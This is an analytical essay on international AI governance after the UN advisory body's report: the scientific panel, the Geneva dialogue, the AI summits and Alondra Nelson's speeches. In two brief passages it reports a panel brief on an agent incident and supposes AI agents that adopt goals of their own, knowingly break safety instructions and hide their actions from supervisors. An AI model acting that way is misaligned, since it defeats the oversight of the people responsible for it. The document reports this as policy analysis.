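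The panel chose two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who had spoken at Nelson's public discussion in Manhattan in 2023. After about three months of work, it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 covering seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The central difficulty, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that governments need good evidence before they regulate but may miss their chance if they wait for it. The report also estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

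The brief on the Hugging Face break-in followed on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance.

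This was close to the special reports on new risks that the advisory body had proposed, and about two months is fast for a UN body. The panel could analyse the incident and recommend better reporting and outside scrutiny, but it had no power to require OpenAI or any government to act.

### The first policy dialogue

Governments altered the second recommendation more than the first. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, one mostly on opportunities and one mostly on risks, but the Assembly settled on one a year. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!. The next is due in New York in May 2027.

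The attendance goes some way towards closing the representation gap, but agreement was harder to find. Guterres opened the meeting by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! found that the statement from the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law.

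The scholars also found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. Access to AI technology came up most consistently, and they thought the dialogue could deliver commitments on it. If they are right, the dialogue may advance the advisory body's recommendations on capacity and funding more than the rules it was meant to compare.

Governments divided over the dialogue's future in November 2026, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development and addresses support for the panel and the dialogue. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom objected, though Canada, Australia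 and New Zealand described their complaints as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue. The vote was only at committee stage, but fewer than half of the participating delegations supported the text, whereas governments had reached consensus in August 2025.

### The other five recommendations

Governments have not created any of the other five structures in the form the advisory body proposed, but they have not formally rejected any of them either. In most cases the Compact gave a related task to an existing institution. The table shows the status of all seven in December 2026.

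| Recommendation | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | 40 members, appointed in February 2026 | Adopted, for non-military AI only |
| 2. Policy dialogue | First session in July 2026 | Adopted, but once a year |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Standards bodies run a shared database | Partly carried out, outside the UN Secretariat |
| 4. Capacity development network | General commitments to cooperate through existing channels | Not set up by the Compact |
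| 5. Global fund for AI | Guterres asked to propose voluntary financing | Under discussion |
| 6. Global AI data framework | UN working group on data governance in general | Replaced by a broader process |
| 7. AI office | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Adopted with a wider remit |

The Compact called on the existing standards bodies to work together. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, and its partners opened a database of AI standards. This provides the register, the simplest part of the third recommendation. The advisory body had also wanted the standards debated and missing ones identified, which a database cannot do.

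Of the recommendations, the fund matters most to poorer countries. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres to develop voluntary financing options, taking the advisory body's proposal into account. In February 2026 he appealed for $3 billion. The advisory body had put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, so that sum would last between three and nine years. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions, and Zambia's complaint suggests that even travel and preparation for a two-day meeting are hard to fund.

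The Compact assigned data governance to a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The group covers data in general, not AI training data in particular.

Of these five recommendations, the seventh came closest to adoption. Gill's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies at the start of 2025. It coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the telecommunication agency and UNESCO, much as the advisory body had proposed for its AI office. Gill sat on the body that recommended such an office and now runs the nearest equivalent, which leaves him open to an obvious question about self-interest. But governments decided on the office, and its staff neither direct the panel's research nor approve its findings.

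The office reports to the Secretary-General, so much of this depends on that person's priorities. Guterres is leaving after ten years, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance.

### Criticism of the interim report

Critics of the interim report mostly complained about omissions. The report described functions without saying who would perform them, which could dissatisfy both people who wanted a strong institution and people who feared one. GPD and ECNL (2024), two organisations that work on human rights and civil society, noted that the report had not specified a structure. While the choice was still open, they wrote a study for the advisory body on how different models might affect human rights.

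The members could fairly reply that they had postponed the decision on purpose. The final report filled the gap, so this criticism has little force against the finished proposals.

### Criticism of the final report

A more lasting complaint is that the final report is too weak. None of its seven structures can make a company or a government change its behaviour. Guterres has since gone further, calling in September 2026 for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, and urging states in November to set up safety safeguards within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported.

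The best defence of the members is that they judged the politics correctly. The US government voted against even a panel that may not prescribe policy, so an agency with inspectors would have had little chance. This explains why they did not recommend an agency, but it does not show that the lighter structures are enough. The members wrote that their calculations would change if the risks became more acute.

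The US government holds the opposite view, that the UN is doing too much. "Overreach" is a strong word for an annual report and a two-day meeting, neither of which can regulate anyone. The American concern makes more sense as a worry about where they might lead, since the final report discusses a future agency. The breadth is part of the appeal for the Group of 77 and China, because few other forums give developing countries a say in how AI develops. But it also limits the science, because forty people writing about seven large subjects in three months cannot have covered them all in great depth.

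The charge of duplication is strongest against the panel. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an existing assessment of advanced AI that inevitably draws on much of the same research. The panel's defenders can point to its wider range of subjects and to the fact that all UN members could vote on who sits on it. But that vote also brings a risk. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. When the Assembly appointed the members, the British representative suggested that they publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

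James Manyika of Google was one of the advisory body's two co-chairs, and Microsoft and OpenAI each had a senior executive among the members, so the body could be criticized as too close to industry. Even so, these members served in a personal capacity and were a small minority of the 39, and the text they agreed to warns against leaving AI to market forces or to "a few developers".

Company influence would matter more in the proposed fund. Companies could donate computing time, models and training, and would have seats on the board alongside governments, charities and UN agencies. A company that gives a country its first AI tools has some influence over what that country buys later. The members wanted independent oversight for this reason, but they left the rules for later.

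Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related criticism of the scientific panel, not of the advisory body. He argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that governments may copy this omission into their policies. He also quotes a bullet point on page 38 of the panel's report that names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The panel evidently knew that people were responsible, so the fault lies more in the definition than in the analysis, but officials drafting a law are more likely to borrow the definition.

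## The AI summits and the lab's later international work

Governments have also discussed AI outside the UN, at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Nelson took part in three of the four held so far.

### How the summits differ from the UN process

All 193 UN member states can speak and vote in the General Assembly, whereas the host government of an AI summit decides whom to invite. The heads of AI companies often get as much attention at the summits as the heads of government. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives attendance as about 100 at Bletchley Park and more than 1,000 in Paris. New Delhi recorded 600,000, but it was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, so the figures are hard to compare.

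The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* points out that the summits have no secretariat or founding agreement. The choice of host is also improvised, and Switzerland's turn in 2027 became certain only during the New Delhi meeting.

Governments usually sign a declaration at the end of a summit, and companies sometimes make separate pledges. The New Delhi summit produced a declaration, a set of commitments on the most advanced AI and several voluntary initiatives, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026). None of this is legally binding, but neither is the UN's Global Digital Compact. The bigger difference is that a General Assembly resolution has the authority of the whole UN membership, while a summit declaration commits only its signatories. The texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul were among the seven initiatives that 118 countries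 had not joined.

The summits have so few fixed rules that each host can change their focus. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, traces a shift from the existential risks of advanced AI at the Bletchley Park summit to its practical effects at the New Delhi summit. The table draws on that account and on the recollections of the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar, who attended all four summits and described them on a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

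| Summit | Main emphasis | Nelson's part |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from the most advanced AI | Participant and speaker |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Bringing companies into the talks formally | None known |
| Paris, February 2025 | Economic opportunity | Steering committee member and dinner speaker |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Practical effects, including in poorer countries | Panel speaker |

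### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Bletchley Park summit opened less than a week after the UN advisory body first met. Nelson attended as an academic. The Institute for Advanced Study lists the summit among the events where she has spoken but does not give her topic. Governments negotiated the summit's declaration, and there is no evidence that she contributed to its wording.

The Institute's list does not include Seoul. In *Alondra Nelson, Biden's Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*, a 2025 Reimagining the Internet interview, Nelson mentioned the South Korean summit only as one of the series and was not quite sure of its name. She probably took no part in it, and there is no sign that her lab did.

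### The Paris speech

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, and Nelson sat on its steering committee. That was a more official role than she had held at Bletchley Park, though it does not show which parts of the programme were her idea. On 10 February 2025 she was one of the speakers at President Macron's dinner at the Élysée Palace, where the guests included several heads of government and US Vice President JD Vance. She later recalled that she had about three minutes to speak and knew people would be eating and drinking.

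In her speech *Three Fallacies*, Nelson (2025) disputed three common assumptions about AI. The first was that its purpose is efficiency and scale. She accepted that AI can speed up growth and raise productivity, but called these functions and said its purpose should be to benefit people. For instance, a hospital that uses AI to halve the length of its appointments has become more efficient, but its patients may be no healthier. Nelson's claim is about goals, so no experiment could prove it right or wrong, but it does affect what a government would measure before calling an AI project a success.

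The third assumption was that AI will inevitably benefit the public. Nelson argued that good outcomes are not "embedded in neural networks" and that markets alone will not produce them. They also need democratic institutions, civil society and the involvement of the people whose lives AI could change. Few people would disagree with this as stated. The main dispute is over how much markets can do without help, which she did not have time to discuss in three minutes.

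She also argued, more contentiously, that governments do not have to choose between safety and progress, competition and collaboration, or rights and innovation, and called each of these "a false choice".

### Whether safety slows progress

Nelson's first example was the catalytic converter, which removes much of the pollution from a car's exhaust. In the United States, the Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less of the main pollutants, and by 1975 most new models had a converter. Regulation drove the spread of the technology. Carmakers would otherwise have had little reason to fit a converter, because buyers have to pay for it but the cleaner air also benefits everyone else. Converters also made cars more expensive and required unleaded petrol.

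Her other historical example, aviation, is similar. Safety rules helped make people willing to fly and allowed airlines to operate across borders, but they also mean that a manufacturer can spend years getting a new aircraft approved. Slower change in return for fewer crashes is probably a very good trade-off.

Both industries also had measurable targets, which AI lacks. An inspector can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe, and engineers know what they have to achieve. Nelson's working group had warned in 2023 that tests of AI systems often could not give credible assurance. A rule with a vague target is less likely to lead to a useful invention.

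Her argument was stronger for research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. She said this work had produced better models, and a model that follows instructions reliably is indeed both safer and more useful. But safety work does not always make a model more useful. If a company delays a launch by two months to test for dangerous abilities and finds none, it has mostly lost two months of sales.

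In the later interview, Nelson put the point more carefully. She said "We make trade-offs all the time" and rejected the idea that the tensions with AI are too extreme for anyone to reconcile. Her examples support this version much better than the one she gave in Paris.

Vance made the opposite case the next day. He promised American dominance in AI and warned other countries, particularly those in the European Union, against "tightening the screws" on the industry. He told the summit that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

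His argument is about a race. If a company's rivals are not slowing down, time spent on safety puts it at a disadvantage even when it improves the product. Nelson's historical examples do not refute this, because in both cases the rules also covered the rivals. Every carmaker that sold in the United States had to meet the American limits, and most of the world's airlines follow common safety standards. So the examples are weak support for one country regulating AI on its own, but fairly good support for countries regulating it together, which Vance's government did not want.

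Vance's case also rests on a weak assumption, that whoever builds fastest will win. A year later, Nelson answered it on commercial grounds in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, a University of Oxford podcast (Nelson and Green, 2026). She argued that AI companies need people to adopt their products, which is difficult when at least half the public distrusts the technology. She added that some companies quietly want a common minimum standard so that careless competitors cannot undercut them. Her point about trust is plausible for hospitals and banks, which are accountable for what they buy, but less convincing for consumers, who have used social media for years without trusting it much.

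Sixty countries, including France, India and China, agreed to the Paris declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. It was the first time either had refused a statement from one of the summits. Their refusal had no legal consequences, but it meant the declaration lacked the support of the leading AI power and of the country that had started the summits.

A month later, in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), Nelson was calmer about the Paris summit than some of her colleagues in AI safety, who had complained that it had moved away from safety. She replied that the French had always planned a broader meeting, though as a member of the steering committee she had some reason to defend it. She also expected almost a decade of work at the OECD, G7 and G20 to survive the change of government in Washington, and pointed out that the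 first Trump administration had taken the United States into the Global Partnership on AI. She left open how this international work would fit with a US government that saw AI as a domestic matter for the United States to lead.

### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. According to the AI Now Institute (2026), a research group in New York, India presented the event as an extension of its role as a bridge between richer and poorer countries. AI Now also helped organise the panel on openness where Nelson spoke on 20 February. Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026) has a transcript.

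People usually call an AI model open if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Nelson objected to treating openness as a yes-or-no question. If a developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data secret, outsiders can run the model but cannot check what it was trained on. She preferred the open-source software movement's older idea of openness, which was also about accountability and shifting power to users. Nelson, who had worked for the Biden administration and so was not a neutral judge, said it had seen openness as a spectrum, while the Trump administration treated it as a binary.

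Nelson conceded that nobody would want open-source AI in nuclear weapons, but she complained that such extreme cases, along with rivalry with China, had become excuses for avoiding accountability in much safer uses.

She also disputed the common view that the Trump administration was leaving AI alone. The panel's moderator, Amba Kak, had suggested that the US government now steers AI through industrial, trade and immigration policy, where the public has less say. Nelson agreed and called the government's approach heavy-handed. The title of her article in *Science*, "The Mirage of AI Deregulation", makes the same point. Her argument partly answers Vance. A government that uses trade policy to shape the industry is intervening in the market, but it is not necessarily requiring anyone to test a model for safety.

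The summit's declaration took a view of openness similar to Nelson's. It supported open-source AI only where circumstances justify it, according to another Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026). Her panel is unlikely to have been the reason, because it was in the last session of the last day, when leaders were already considering their final message, as Forster (2026) reported for the news agency AFP. That same day, the US delegation warned against centralised control of AI, while Guterres promoted the UN's new scientific panel.

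Nelson praised the organisers for opening the summit to the public, and hundreds of thousands of people attended. But Alanoca and Okolo report that she criticised the dates, which coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and the exclusion of civil society groups from the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. Her own panel, the only one made up entirely of women, met in a distant room.

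### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support an international review of the science of AI safety, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. This became the International AI Safety Report, which covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Another followed in early February 2026, according to *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*, which King's College London published before the New Delhi summit.

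Nelson has been a senior adviser to the report since 2024. The Institute's biography does not describe her duties, but advisers on projects like this usually comment on drafts, while the chair and a team of writers decide what goes in. Her title does not make her responsible for any particular finding.

The report's task overlaps a good deal with that of the UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. Both collect existing research for governments and leave policy decisions to them. For example, if researchers find that AI agents can hide their actions from the people supervising them, both groups would have to assess the same experiments. AI's effect on wages in poorer countries fits better within the UN panel's wider scope.

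Nelson said in September 2024 that she wanted the UN panel to complement existing safety work. The panel could do this most easily by relying on the Safety Report for technical risks and spending its time on subjects the report leaves out.

### Minerals and the AI supply chain

At the UN in 2024, Nelson reminded her fellow panellists that people in poorer countries were worried about mining as well as about missing out on AI. Her lab held a workshop on the subject in Princeton on 3 June 2025 for 23 people, including mining researchers, AI scholars and journalists. In her opening remarks at a public event the evening before, Nelson described a "hidden architecture" of AI that includes copper mines in Chile (Nelson, 2025, *RARE/EARTH*).

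The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI and Geopolitics* sets out the lab's argument that most discussions of the AI industry begin too late, with data, chips and cloud computing. If they began with minerals, water and land, countries in the Global South would appear as suppliers that the industry cannot do without, rather than as latecomers waiting for help. As suppliers, these countries could, at least in principle, set conditions. By contrast, the UN advisory body's final report focuses mostly on how poorer countries can get access to AI.

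In August 2025 the lab published a summary of the discussion, *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025). Nelson was one of its four authors. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. The summary does not claim to represent a consensus, so it is a record of arguments rather than a set of recommendations from the lab.

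The most useful argument for AI governance comes from the history of mining. The industry has many rules and voluntary standards, including section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, which requires companies to report on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours. Participants thought many of these had failed because nobody enforced them. They gave more credit to the International Monetary Fund, which had threatened to suspend a $300 million loan to the Congolese government because the government would not disclose a contract.

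If they are right, the advisory body's plans for a standards exchange and a yearly meeting may fall short. Both can make rules clearer, but mining already had clear rules and lacked someone who could withhold money or market access from those who broke them.

Several participants argued that countries gain real bargaining power only once they refine minerals as well as mine them. One idea was to charge more for minerals that will go into military products. Others doubted that this could work for AI. If a country sells refined gallium to a chipmaker whose chips end up in a data centre that serves both a hospital and an army, the country has no practical way of knowing which price to charge.

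Other parts of the summary are weaker. It mentions data centres that need replacing every two or three years, which may be true of some chips but hardly of the buildings. The participants had little data on how much of each mineral AI uses. Most lithium goes into batteries, for example, so AI may be responsible for only a small part of the harm at lithium mines. Some participants also objected that land seizures and labour abuses in mining are much older than AI and would continue without it. That weakens the case for blaming AI, though a growing and very rich industry might still be a good target for pressure.

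The summary ends with research questions, such as how to trace minerals through the supply chain, and does not propose a new international body. One participant welcomed Colombia's campaign for a binding treaty on tracing minerals but warned that it would not solve everything.

### Nelson's recent views on international governance

On the Oxford podcast, Nelson used a comparison from genetics to explain what she thinks is missing. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, and the international reaction was swift and almost entirely hostile. Nelson attributed that reaction to years of earlier discussion, much of it through a programme on ethical, legal and social questions that began with the Human Genome Project. She said there is no similar reaction when a young person dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and that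 people instead argue about whether the chatbot was to blame.

She proposes "thick alignment", which means discussing a technology's values and likely uses widely before companies release it, instead of relying on narrow technical tests. She does not claim that this would prevent every harm, and admits that such discussion did not stop the gene editing. The comparison is a little unfair to AI regulators, because editing an embryo is a single deliberate act that almost everyone had agreed was wrong, while the cause of a suicide can be very hard to establish. Earlier discussion might have produced agreement on what chatbots should do when a user is in danger, but people would still have had to investigate each case.

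Nelson has also spoken at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, according to the Institute, which gives neither the year nor her subject. The *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reported that Xi Jinping gave the conference's keynote address in July 2026. It saw the conference as a chance for Beijing to promote its own model of AI development. Nelson may have spoken in a different year, so her appearance is little evidence of what she thinks of that model.

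On 22 October 2026, Nelson returned to the theme of her Paris speech in a talk about who gets to build the future, published in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026). She began with a manifesto in which Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped to start, laments that nobody built the nuclear-powered car Ford imagined in 1958.
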